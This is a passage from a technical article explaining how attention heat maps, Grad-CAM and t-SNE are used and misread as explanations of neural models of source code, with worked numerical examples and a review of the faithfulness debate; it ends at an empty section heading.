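# Attention weights, Grad-CAM and t-SNE as explanations of deep models of source code

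## Code models and the three tools used to explain them

A code model is a neural network trained on source code to classify, summarise, search, complete or generate it. Large code models power commercial assistants such as GitHub Copilot and Claude Code. Smaller ones do a single job, such as flagging functions that contain a security flaw. Both return an output without an explanation, so researchers often try to explain it with a picture. Software-engineering papers commonly use heat maps of attention weights, gradient heat maps made with Grad-CAM, and scatter plots made with t-SNE. These pictures are easy to produce and look at, but it is much harder to establish whether they reflect what the network computed.

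Four tasks recur in this research. In vulnerability detection, the model receives a function and returns a probability that it contains a security flaw, and some detectors also rank the lines. In summarisation, the model writes a short English description of the code. Repair turns faulty code into a corrected version. Generation produces a function from a written description, and researchers often score it on HumanEval, OpenAI's set of 164 Python problems with tests. Cao, Sun and colleagues (2025) reviewed 108 papers on explainability in *A Systematic Literature Review on Explainability for ML/DL-based Software Engineering* and counted 14 on vulnerability detection, seven on program synthesis, three on summarisation and two on repair. The largest group, 19 papers, dealt with predicting which files or commits contain bugs. Yes-or-no tasks are easier to explain because a classifier has only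 one output, while a generator has one for every token it writes.

### A short function and its structure

The following Python function subtracts one number from another.

```python
def spread(max_value, min_value):
    v = max_value - min_value
    return v
```

Python's tokeniser splits this into fifteen tokens, not counting line breaks and indentation. The middle line has five: `v`, `=`, `max_value`, `-` and `min_value`. Python's rules determine the tokens, so extra spaces around the minus sign don't change them.

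A code model's tokeniser splits text into character sequences it has learned are frequent, so `max_value` may become the subtokens `max`, `_` and `value`. The split varies between models and can depend on a single space. In *TokDrift* (Li, Deng and Nie, 2025), one tokeniser splits `.factorial` into `.factor` and `ial`, but keeps `factorial` whole when a space follows the dot. Li, Deng and Nie rewrote programs in ways that changed the tokens but not the meaning. The best of the nine models they tested, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, switched between a correct and an incorrect answer in 6.09% of the affected cases. Heat maps also colour subtokens rather than whole names, so anyone who wants one colour for `max_value` must first decide how to combine the scores of its subtokens.

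A parser arranges the tokens into a tree of the program's grammatical parts, called a syntax tree. The node names below come from Python's grammar, given on the *ast* page of the Python documentation.

```
FunctionDef  spread
├─ arguments  max_value, min_value
├─ Assign
│  ├─ Name  v
│  └─ BinOp
│     ├─ Name  max_value
│     ├─ Sub
│     └─ Name  min_value
└─ Return
   └─ Name  v
```

In the tree, `max_value` and `min_value` are neighbours under the same `BinOp` node, while the two occurrences of `v` are in separate branches. Data flow links the places where a program sets a value to the places where it uses that value, so here it links the `v` in the second line to the `v` after `return`. *GraphCodeBERT* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2020) uses the same subtraction as its example and describes data flow as "where-the-value-comes-from". Its graph also has links from `max_value` and `min_value`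 to the `v` they determine. Renaming `v` throughout would leave every link in place, which is useful because programmers do not always choose informative names.

The network represents each token as an embedding, a list of numbers that it recomputes at each layer. CodeBERT, a 2020 model that appears in much of this literature, has 12 layers and uses 768 numbers per token, according to *What does Transformer learn about source code?* (2022). A whole function can also have an embedding, such as the average of its tokens' embeddings.

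### Four kinds of network

Encoders and decoders are both transformers, which are networks built around attention. Each layer computes a token's new embedding as a weighted mixture of information from the tokens available to it. These weights, called attention weights, are between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. Each layer runs several of these computations in parallel, and each one is called an attention head.

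An encoder processes the whole input at once, so each token can use information from the tokens before and after it. CodeBERT is an encoder that researchers use mainly for classification and search. GraphCodeBERT is also an encoder, but it adds the program's variables to the input as extra nodes. It forces some attention weights to zero, so that one variable node can use information from another only where a data-flow link joins them. A heat map of the weights between variable nodes would therefore partly show structure that the designers built in.

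A decoder works from left to right, with each token drawing only on itself and earlier tokens. It repeatedly predicts the next token, which makes it suited to generation. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes Code Llama and DeepSeek-Coder as decoders and CodeT5 as an encoder joined to a decoder.

A convolutional network slides small filters along its input and records how strongly each filter responds at each position, producing feature maps. DeepJIT, which predicts whether a code change will introduce a defect, uses this kind of network.

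A graph network takes a syntax tree or a data-flow graph as input and passes information along the links, so that each node's embedding depends on its neighbours. Only some graph networks weight the neighbours by attention. *A Comparison of Code Embeddings and Beyond* (2021) could not use attention to compare all its models, because its gated graph network, tree-based convolutional network and LSTM (an older design that processes tokens in sequence) had no attention weights.

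| Network | Attention weights | Grad-CAM | t-SNE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Available in every layer | Needs adapting, as there are no convolutional feature maps | Applicable |
| Decoder | Available, but only towards the same or earlier tokens | Needs adapting | Applicable |
| Convolutional | Absent unless the designer added an attention layer | Applicable directly | Applicable |
| Graph | Available only in designs with attention | Needs adapting, with scores on nodes | Applicable |

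### What each picture shows

An attention heat map shows links between tokens. For the function above, it might show how much weight the `v` after `return` gives to `max_value` in one head of one layer. CodeBERT has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so it produces 144 maps for every input. Even if the fifteen tokens were not split and no special tokens were added, each map would hold 225 weights and the full set 32,400. Any single picture therefore shows a selection or an average of these weights. Attention weights are also an intermediate step, and the model does much more computation before it produces an output.

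With Grad-CAM, the researcher picks one output score, such as the score for "defective", and the method finds the regions that raise it. It does this using gradients, which measure how sensitive the score is to small changes inside the network. Each region gets one value for that score, and the method gives no information about links between regions.

t-SNE takes the embeddings of many functions or tokens and plots them as dots on a plane, so that embeddings close to each other tend to stay close. If vulnerable and safe functions form separate clusters, the embeddings probably differ between the two groups. t-SNE does not score parts of the input, so the plot cannot colour the code or show which line of a function made the difference.

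t-SNE does not explain predictions, but authors still group it with methods that do. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Data Bugs on Deep Learning Models* (Shah, Rahman and Khomh, 2024) lists it with attention analysis and Grad-CAM under "Model Explanation" and describes using it to explain predictions. The study uses attention weights for LineVul, a transformer that detects vulnerabilities; t-SNE for a convolutional network that detects duplicate bug reports; and Grad-CAM for DeepJIT. These choices are sensible, but because each tool was applied to a different model and task, the resulting visualizations can't be used to check one another.

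The word "attention" causes a similar confusion. *Do Large Language Models Pay Similar Attention Like Human Programmers* (Kou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses "model attention" for any measure of how important an input token is to the model. Its twelve ways of computing this include methods based on gradients and methods that only alter the input, neither of which reads attention weights.

### Attribution, faithfulness and plausibility

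An attribution is a score for each part of the input, intended as a measure of how much that part contributed to the output. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, work with a strict version. Remove one segment *i* from the input *x*, run the model again, and record the change:

Δℓ(*i*) = ℓ(*x*) − ℓ(*x* without *i*)

Here ℓ is the log-odds of one answer against the other, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. A large positive value means that the segment strongly supported the answer. Attention weights and Grad-CAM are computed without removing segments, so experiments are needed to check whether their scores agree with these measurements.

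An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the model computed, and plausible to the degree that it looks right to a person. A person can judge plausibility by looking at the explanation, but not faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem because researchers cannot observe the decision process directly and must rely on proxy tests, whose results can vary with the task and the model. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes one such test, which is whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs.

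*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) gives a stricter definition with two conditions. The scores must predict the effects of a stated family of changes to the input, within a stated tolerance, and the model's training must have covered inputs changed in that way. The training condition matters especially for source code. Deleting the minus sign from `spread` turns the middle line into `v = max_value min_value`, which is not valid Python. If a model was trained mostly on working programs, its output may change because the line is malformed, and the size of that change then reveals little about what the minus sign contributed in the intact function.

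An invented example shows how a highlight can be plausible but unfaithful. Suppose a detector flags a C function as vulnerable, and the heat map is brightest on a call to `strcpy`, a copying routine notorious for writing past the end of its buffer. A security engineer would find that convincing. But replacing the call with a safe one doesn't change the detector's score, while renaming the function reverses its verdict. The network had learned to associate a prefix in the function's name with vulnerability, because most vulnerable examples in the training data came from one project whose function names share that prefix.

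Shah and colleagues trained 60 vulnerability detectors, half on clean data and half on data with wrong labels. They added up the attention that each token received from all the others, so scores can exceed 1. In the clean group, `uint16_t` scored 88.9 and the network field `laddr` 85.7. In the other group, high-scoring tokens included `static` (50.8) and newline characters (54.2). Shah and colleagues concluded that the cleanly trained models had a comprehensive understanding of security-related code. Those models did detect vulnerabilities better. LineVul reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 88.45% on clean data, against 73% to 80% for versions that showed symptoms of faulty data. But `uint16_t` is an ordinary integer type that also occurs in safe code. Its score shows that other tokens attended to it, but not whether the verdict would change without it. The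 conclusion that the models understand security therefore rests on the tokens looking relevant to it, and Shah and colleagues themselves list the subjective reading of such pictures as a threat to the study's validity.

### Access to the model

Attention weights exist only inside the network. Researchers can extract them from a model whose weights are open to download, although *Explainable AI for Pre-Trained Code Models* (2022) notes that the software library behind CodeBERT does not return them by default. Grad-CAM needs a layer's feature maps and gradients, so the researcher must be able to backpropagate from the network's output. t-SNE needs only embeddings, which some companies sell as a service, so a researcher can make a plot without having the model itself. Comparing layers, as *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn* (2024) did by plotting token embeddings from every layer,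 does require access to the model's internal layers.

As of December 2026, the strongest models are closed. Outsiders can send text to a company's servers and receive text back, but they cannot see attention weights or gradients. Chlenski and colleagues report that most commercial interfaces provide at most the log-probabilities of a few likely tokens, and that those for the Claude and GPT-5 families provide none. Kou and colleagues lacked this access to GPT-4, so they had to alter the task description and observe how the output changed. Their other five models were open and had between 1.3 and 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

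Chlenski and colleagues tested whether open models can stand in for closed ones by comparing eleven models on yes-or-no questions about English passages. When an open model was paired with a closed one, one model's predictions explained a median 67% of the variation in the other's. For the effects of deleting a sentence, the median was 40%. Average attention patterns had a median similarity of 90% across the open models, but they explained only about 0.1% of the variation in how closed models responded to deletions. The questions involved no source code, so the figures may not carry over exactly, but they give little reason to treat the attention map of a small open model as evidence of how a large closed one works.

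Closed access is only part of the reason why the evidence comes from small models, since some open models are very large. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* lists Qwen3-Coder with 480 billion parameters and Kimi-K2 with about a trillion. Computing resources are another constraint, because an attention map grows with the square of the input's length. For an input of 100,000 tokens, a single head needs 10 billion attention weights. *Follow-up Attention* (2022) noted that earlier attention studies of code had kept to relatively small transformers. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (September 2026) still used CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT, CodeT5 and a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder for its fine-tuning experiments, and studied larger models such as GPT-4o-mini only through prompts.

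## How attention weights and gradients become heat maps, and what theory says about them

### One row of an attention map

An attention head computes three vectors from each token's embedding: a query, a key and a value. It compares one token's query with the keys of all the tokens to obtain the weights, then mixes the values in those proportions. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, gives the whole computation in one line:

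Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*) *V*

The matrices *Q*, *K* and *V* hold the queries, keys and values, one row per token, and *d* is the number of entries in a key. Softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total for the row, which makes every weight positive and each row sum to 1. Without the division by √*d*, long vectors would produce scores so large that softmax would give almost all the weight to one token.

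The snippet `return a - b` has four tokens. If a head with *d* = 4 gives the minus sign the query (1, 1, 0, 2), the weights in the minus sign's row are as follows.

| Token | Key | Dot product with query | Divided by √4 | Exponential | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `return` | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| `a` | (2, 0, 0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.53 |
| `-` | (0, 2, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.20 |
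| `b` | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.20 |

A heat map of this row would colour `a` most strongly. In a decoder, the minus sign cannot attend to `b`, which comes later, so the total includes only the other three exponentials and the weight on `a` rises to 0.67. This happens without any change to `a`, because each weight is a share of a total that depends on which tokens are available.

### Choosing and averaging heads and layers

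The same layer has other heads, each with its own queries and keys. Suppose two of them produce the second and third rows below for the same minus sign.

| | `return` | `a` | `-` | `b` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.07 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Head 2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Head 3 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| Maximum | 0.94 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

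When the three heads are averaged, `return` is the brightest token, although two of the heads give it almost no weight. An author could print head 1 or head 2 to show that the model connects an operator with its operands, and a sceptic could print head 3 to dispute this. All three pictures would accurately show some of the weights. No standard method reduces all the weights to one picture, and *Follow-up Attention* compared ten ways of processing the weights of a single model, CodeGen.

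When the tokeniser splits an identifier, whoever draws the heat map must also choose how to combine the subtokens' weights. If `max`, `_` and `value` receive weights of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, the whole name scores 0.6 by addition and 0.2 by averaging. Saad and Sharma (2023), in *Naturalness of Attention*, averaged the weights when they turned CodeBERT's attention maps into maps over whole words. Addition favours names with many pieces, but averaging dims a long name relative to a short one that the tokeniser left whole.

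Combining layers is harder to justify, because a position does not hold the same information throughout the network. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) used gradients to estimate how much each input token influenced each later embedding in BERT, the English encoder whose design CodeBERT largely follows. Across 408 short English examples, a token's median contribution to the embedding at its own position fell from 30.6% after the first layer to 14.4% by layer 6 and 10.7% after the last layer. In the last two layers, about 30% of embeddings were influenced more by some other token than by their own.

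So a strong link between `-` and `a` in layer 10 joins two mixtures of the whole snippet, to which those tokens may have contributed only a little. Adding up the attention a position receives across layers treats its different mixtures as if they were the same. The labels on the map are still meaningful, because a token's identity survives the mixing even when most of the content comes from other tokens. Brunner and colleagues showed this by training a linear transformation that recovered the original token from 93% of last-layer embeddings.

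### Why a weight is not a contribution

The softmax row fixes the proportions of the mixture but says nothing about the size of what goes into it. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, rewrote a head's output for token *i* as a sum over the tokens *j*:

*y*ᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ *f*(*x*ⱼ)

Here αᵢⱼ is the attention weight and *f*(*x*ⱼ) is the embedding of token *j* after the head converts it to a value and projects it back to full size. They proposed measuring the length of the product, ‖αᵢⱼ *f*(*x*ⱼ)‖, instead of the weight alone. Suppose the transformed vectors of `return`, `a`, `-` and `b` in head 1 have lengths 1, 0.5, 1 and 3. The products then have lengths 0.07, 0.27, 0.20 and 0.60, so the brightest token is `b` rather than `a`.

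Kobayashi and colleagues tested this on BERT with 992 passages from Wikipedia. The model adds a marker at the start of the input and separator markers after each paragraph, and earlier work had found that these markers, along with commas and full stops, receive very large weights. Their transformed vectors were short, so they contributed little. For separators, the rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69, so the heads that gave them the most weight tended to shrink them the most. For ordinary words it was only −0.06. Since the weights in a row must sum to 1, a head must still distribute them when no token provides useful information, and placing them on a marker with a short vector has little effect on the output. This also explains an earlier observation that changing the weights on separators barely affected BERT's predictions. Common words also had shorter vectors than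 rare ones, but their weights were no lower.

Saad and Sharma found that, on Java and Python, CodeBERT also gives the most attention to its opening and closing markers, although they contribute less than identifiers. Deleting the markers from a heat map and rescaling the rest therefore enlarges what may be a small share of the total attention.

Vector length is a better measure than the raw weight, but it ignores direction. Two long vectors pointing opposite ways cancel, and a long vector may point in a direction that the output layer does not use. The length also describes only one step inside one layer. A transformer adds the output of its attention heads to the token's embedding through a residual connection. In the example, the head's output can be no longer than 1.14, the sum of the four products. If the minus sign's embedding has length 10, that head changes it by at most a little over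 a tenth, however bright the heat map is. A feed-forward network then transforms the result, and later layers can amplify or discard the head's contribution.

### Different weights with the same output

Several sets of weights can also produce exactly the same output. Suppose that the transformed vectors in head 1 are single numbers, 0 for `return`, 2 for `a`, 1 for `-` and 3 for `b`. The weights 0.07, 0.53, 0.20 and 0.20 give

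0.07 × 0 + 0.53 × 2 + 0.20 × 1 + 0.20 × 3 = 1.86

The weights 0.07, 0.13, 0.40 and 0.40 also give 1.86, so every later layer receives the same number. But the second map is dim at `a`, where the first is brightest.

Brunner and colleagues proved that different attention weights can produce the same head output whenever the input is sufficiently longer than the head's value vectors. Suppose the input has *n* tokens and each value vector has length *m*. The tokens' transformed vectors span at most *m* dimensions, so when *n* exceeds *m*, some of them are combinations of others. The weights in a row can then change in at least *n* − *m* − 1 independent directions without changing the head's output or the row's total of 1. Softmax never produces an exact zero, so small enough changes also keep the weights positive. In CodeBERT *m* is 64, so for a function of 512 tokens, each row can change in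 at least 447 independent directions without affecting the prediction.

As a remedy, Brunner and colleagues proposed "effective attention", which subtracts the part of the weights that has no influence on the output. In BERT, it matches raw attention exactly for inputs shorter than 64 tokens and differs more as inputs grow longer. It also removes the peak on separators in the middle layers, which agrees with the vector-length analysis. But effective weights can be negative, so they are no longer proportions. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) defines a different correction that keeps the weights as proportions.

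The proof has a gap that matters for interpretation because it covers all weights that would give the same output, whether or not a real head's queries and keys could produce them. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) included the queries and keys in the analysis and found that the size of the keys strongly affects whether the weights can be recovered from the output. A trained model does compute one definite set of weights for each input, but the theorem implies that a visible difference between two maps need not have affected the result.

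### Is attention an explanation?

Two papers from 2019 turned this into a public dispute. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained networks on tasks such as classifying film reviews, news articles and hospital notes. Most of their models were bidirectional LSTMs, which process the text in both directions, followed by a single attention layer. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if the attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction.

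Jain and Wallace used Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, to compare how attention, gradients and the effect of deleting each word ranked the words in a text. On film reviews, the average τ was 0.37 between attention and gradients and about 0.30 between attention and deletion. On posts about hockey and baseball, τ between attention and gradients was 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other. Gradients and deletion generally agreed with each other considerably better than either did with attention. When Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with a layer that handled each word separately, τ between attention and gradients rose to about 0.65 on both tasks. The low agreement therefore probably arose because the LSTM mixed neighbouring words before the attention layer, and transformers mix tokens at every layer.

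They then altered the attention weights of trained models directly. For each text, they searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the predicted probability by no more than 0.01. In one negative film review, the original map highlighted "waste" and the substitute highlighted "was", but the model's verdict stayed the same. Such substitutes were easy to find in most datasets. One exception was the notes of patients whom the model classed as diabetic, where a few words clearly indicate the diagnosis and moving attention off them did change the output.

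Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the first experiment and disputed the second. They argued that a model learns its attention layer together with its other parts, so weights inserted by hand do not come from any trained model. The search for alternative weights also started over for each text. Reviews in the set average 179 words, and the network reduces each review to one number, so it is to be expected that many combinations of weights give the same answer. Finding a second explanation also does not make the first one false.

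They proposed four checks:

- They fixed all the weights to be equal and retrained. F1 on film reviews fell only from 0.902 to 0.879, and on news articles from 0.964 to 0.960. In such cases, they wrote, "attention is not explanation if you don't need it".
- They trained eight models that differed only in their random starting point. On short film-review sentences the attention stayed similar, but on the notes of patients without diabetes it varied a great deal, even with no adversary involved.
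- They gave the weights to a simpler network that processes each word without its context. On film reviews, it reached an F1 of 0.863 with equal weights and 0.905 with the LSTM's weights.
- They trained an adversary, a complete second model that had to match the first one's predictions across a whole dataset while using different weights. On film reviews it kept an F1 of 0.906 with clearly different attention. When the simpler network used weights from an adversary of this kind, however, its F1 dropped to 0.700.

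The two papers agree on more than their titles suggest. Jain and Wallace's finding that attention correlates weakly with other measures stands. Wiegreffe and Pinter confirmed that two trained models can make equally good predictions with different maps, although they also showed that the maps can vary less freely than the hand-altered weights had suggested. Their experiment with the simpler network showed that learned weights do carry information about which words matter. A researcher can therefore reasonably use an attention map to decide where to look first, but not to conclude that a detector flagged a function because of the brightest token.

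Neither paper studied transformers or source code, so their numbers do not transfer directly to CodeBERT. Their checks still apply, and any paper that prints an attention map would be more informative if it also tested equal weights and repeated the training runs. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) questioned the premise of the argument by asking why anyone who wants to score input tokens faithfully would prefer attention to methods designed for that purpose. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) judged that the debate was unlikely to end soon.

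Later results are also mixed. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) compared eight attribution methods on English text with Llama-3.1-70B. Raw attention from the last layer had the best average on one of the two measures. But when Huang and Chan held the attention of two smaller models fixed during the test, several other methods consistently beat raw attention.

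### Gradients as scores for tokens

Gradient methods start from an output score and measure its rate of change with respect to each token's embedding. That gradient has one entry for every number in the embedding, but a heat map needs one number per token. Saliency uses the length of the gradient. Input times gradient multiplies each entry of the embedding by the matching entry of the gradient and adds up the results:

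saliency(*i*) = ‖∂*s*/∂*x*ᵢ‖

input × gradient(*i*) = *x*ᵢ · ∂*s*/∂*x*ᵢ

Saliency and input times gradient can rank inputs differently even for a simple sum. Let the score be *s* = 3*x*₁ + *x*₂, with *x*₁ = 0.1 and *x*₂ = 2. Saliency gives 3 for the first input and 1 for the second, because the score is more sensitive to the first. Input times gradient gives 0.3 and 2, the amounts each input adds to the score.

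Because neural networks are not simple sums, a gradient describes only how the output changes very close to the current input. For example, *f*(*x*) = min(*x*, 1) rises until *x* reaches 1 and stays flat afterwards. At *x* = 2 the gradient is 0, so both methods give the input a score of 0, even though setting *x* to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. This problem is called saturation. A detector might saturate if its "vulnerable" score had already reached its maximum, so that small changes to the decisive evidence no longer affected the score.

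Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), avoids the problem by averaging gradients along a path. The path runs in a straight line from a baseline *x*′, such as an input of zeros, to the actual input:

IGᵢ(*x*) = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x*′ + *t*(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ d*t*

For min(*x*, 1) with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. Its average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, which equals the change in output. The scores always add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′), a property called completeness. They also depend on the baseline. In this example, a baseline of 1 gives a score of 0, because the function is flat between 1 and 2.

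The methods diverge further when there are two pieces of evidence. Suppose a function contains two unsafe `strcpy` calls, with *x*₁ = *x*₂ = 1, and a detector's score is min(*x*₁ + *x*₂, 1). Both gradients are 0. Deleting one call leaves the score at 1 because the other is enough, so the deletion measure Δℓ from the previous section would also be 0 for each call. Integrated gradients gives each call 0.5. All these values are correct because they measure different things, but a heat map seldom shows which quantity it plots.

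Gradients are also harder to interpret for source code than for images, because a pixel can become slightly brighter but a token can only be replaced by a different token. A gradient with respect to a token's embedding describes the effect of a small change to that embedding, and the changed embedding may match no token. An actual edit, such as replacing `<` with `<=`, swaps one embedding for another. The gradient may predict the effect of that edit well or badly, and only running the model on the edited program will show which.

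### Grad-CAM, step by step

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) developed Grad-CAM for networks that classify images. It produces scores at a convolutional layer, usually the last one, where features are most abstract but still tied to a location. For code, *A*ᵏᵢ is the value of feature map *k* at position *i* in the token sequence, *n* is the number of positions, and *y* is the score of the chosen class before the network converts it to a probability.

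The method grew out of an earlier one, class activation mapping (CAM), which works only for networks that average each feature map to a single number and then take a weighted sum of the averages:

*y* = Σₖ *w*ₖ (1/*n*) Σᵢ *A*ᵏᵢ = (1/*n*) Σᵢ Σₖ *w*ₖ *A*ᵏᵢ

Swapping the order of the sums shows that position *i* contributes Σₖ *w*ₖ *A*ᵏᵢ to the score, up to the constant 1/*n*. CAM displays this quantity. Most networks have no such weights *w*ₖ, so Grad-CAM replaces them with averaged gradients.

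1. Compute the gradient of the class score with respect to every entry of every feature map, ∂*y*/∂*A*ᵏᵢ.
2. Average the gradients within each map to get one weight per map: αₖ = (1/*n*) Σᵢ ∂*y*/∂*A*ᵏᵢ.
3. Add the maps together, each multiplied by its weight: Σₖ αₖ *A*ᵏᵢ.
4. Replace negative results with zero, an operation called ReLU, to keep only the evidence in favour of the class.

Software then usually rescales the result to run from 0 to 1 and stretches it to the length of the input. Selvaraju and colleagues note that the starting point can be any differentiable output, such as a word in a caption, and not just a class. A researcher could therefore use the same method to explain one token of a generated summary.

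Here is the calculation for `return a - b` with two feature maps.

| | `return` | `a` | `-` | `b` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature map 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Gradient for map 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Feature map 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Gradient for map 2 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Weighted sum | −0.5 | 2 | −1 | 4 |
| Grad-CAM | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

The gradients average 1 for the first map and −0.5 for the second. Weighting the maps by these averages gives the sum in the fifth row. After rescaling, `b` has the maximum brightness of 1 and `a` has 0.5.

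### Highlighting places the model did not use

The gradient for the first map is 0 at `b`, so a small change there would not change the score. Grad-CAM still makes `b` the brightest token, because step 2 averages the gradient of 4 at `a` over the whole map, and `b` has the largest value in that map.

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, identified this flaw and proposed leaving out the average. Their method, HiResCAM, multiplies each feature-map entry by its own gradient:

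HiResCAMᵢ = Σₖ (∂*y*/∂*A*ᵏᵢ) *A*ᵏᵢ

In the example this gives −1, 8, −2 and 0, so only `a` remains visible after ReLU. If the network ends in one fully connected layer, which computes a weighted sum of all the feature-map entries plus a constant, these numbers are the terms of that sum. They add up to 5, so the class score is 5 plus the constant. Setting the first map to zero at `a` would lower the score by 8, while setting it to zero at `b` would change nothing. Grad-CAM can even give a positive value to a token that lowers the score. If the gradient at `b` were −1 instead of 0, `b` would lower the score, but the first map's average gradient would be 0.75 and `b` would still be the brightest token.

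Draelos and Carin's guarantee applies to the last convolutional layer of a network that ends in a single fully connected layer. If the network averages each feature map before that layer, as in CAM, the gradients within a map are all equal and the two methods give identical heat maps. Networks for text often use max pooling instead, which keeps only the largest value in each map. The gradient is then zero everywhere except at that maximum. For the first map in the table, pooling would discard the 2 at `a` and keep the 4 at `b`, but Grad-CAM, based on that map alone, would still show `a` half as bright as `b`.

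In Draelos and Carin's experiments on photographs, Grad-CAM's highlights were often larger and rounder than HiResCAM's. For one image, Grad-CAM suggested that the network had recognised a potted plant from the plant alone, while HiResCAM showed that other parts of the picture had contributed. On code, a highlight that spreads like this would cover neighbouring lines and so be more likely to include the line the reader hoped to see.

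Even HiResCAM's guarantee applies to positions in a feature map, not tokens in the file. A filter that spans three tokens produces its output at one position, and stacking layers widens the span. The score at `a` may therefore also depend on `return` and the minus sign.

### Versions for transformers and graph networks

In a transformer, a layer's embeddings can play the part of the feature maps. Arrange them in a table with one row per token and one column per entry. Each column is then a list of values along the token sequence, and Grad-CAM's formula carries over:

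α_c = (1/*n*) Σᵢ ∂*y*/∂*H*ᵢ_c    *L*ᵢ = ReLU(Σ_c α_c *H*ᵢ_c)

Here *H*ᵢ_c is entry *c* of token *i*'s embedding. The choice of layer can ruin the result. Many classifiers built on encoders use only the final embedding of the marker at the start of the input, so at the last layer every other token has a gradient of exactly zero. Averaging spreads the marker's gradient across the sequence, and the map then highlights any token whose final embedding points in the same direction as that gradient, even though the classifier never used that embedding. A HiResCAM version at the same layer would correctly highlight only the marker, but it wouldn't show how the other tokens contributed. The method needs an earlier layer, where information from all the tokens is still being passed to the marker, and a paper that reports such a map should state which layer it used.

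For a graph network, the rows stand for nodes. Networks that classify whole graphs combine the node embeddings by taking their mean, sum or maximum before the final prediction (Longa, Azzolin and colleagues, 2024, *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks*). With a mean or a sum, every node's embedding has the same gradient, so Grad-CAM loses no information at that layer when it averages the gradients. Taking the maximum brings back the problem from max pooling.

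Interpreting the coloured nodes takes more care. Information travels one link per layer, so after two layers a node's embedding depends on nodes up to two links away. In the syntax tree of `spread` from the previous section, a bright `BinOp` node could reflect the subtraction itself, the names `max_value` and `min_value` below it, or the assignment above it. Some designs also merge nodes into clusters between layers, so the rows of later layers no longer correspond to nodes in the original tree. The researcher then has to trace the scores back through the clusters or use an earlier layer.

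### Grad-ELLM, a gradient method for decoders

Huang and Chan designed Grad-ELLM for decoders, where each generated token needs its own explanation. It takes the score *l* of the next token before softmax and computes its gradient with respect to the attention output *o* at the last position, from which the decoder makes its prediction. The score for input token *i* at one layer is

*H*ᵢ = ReLU(Σ_c *w*_c λᵢ *v*ᵢ_c), with *w*_c = ∂*l*/∂*o*_c

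where *v*ᵢ is the token's value vector and λᵢ is a weight based on how well its key matches the query. The method then combines the scores from several layers.

Grad-ELLM closely resembles Grad-CAM. Both use gradients to weight the channels, add up the weighted channels and keep the positive part. Huang and Chan do not cite Grad-CAM, but present their method as an adaptation of Grad-ECLIP, which explains CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Unlike Grad-CAM, Grad-ELLM takes the gradient at a single position, so it does not average over positions and avoids the flaw that Draelos and Carin found. Like the analysis by Kobayashi and colleagues, it also takes account of the value vectors, and the gradient adds information about direction, which vector length omits.

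The derivation approximates the path from each layer's attention output to the final score as linear, and leaves out the feed-forward networks between the layers. Huang and Chan also replace the softmax weights with raw query-key scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1. In the first example of this section, the scores 0, 4, 2 and 2 would become 0, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, whereas the model used weights of 0.07, 0.53, 0.20 and 0.20. Rescaling brings out tokens that softmax would have pushed close to zero, but the rescaled scores are not the proportions in which the model mixed the values.

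Huang and Chan tested Grad-ELLM on film reviews, reading comprehension, story questions and biographies, but not on source code. One measure records how far the output shifts when high-scoring words are removed. Grad-ELLM had the best average on this measure, with 0.919 against 0.887 for the runner-up on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.520 against 0.517 on Mistral-7B. No method was consistently best on the complementary measure, which keeps the high-scoring words. Huang and Chan used these same scores to choose the number of layers for each dataset and model, while most of the rival methods ran on default settings, so the small lead on Mistral is weak evidence of an advantage. Grad-ELLM takes about a third of a second per review, compared with 45 seconds for a method that blanks out tokens one by one.

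### Randomised models and impossibility proofs

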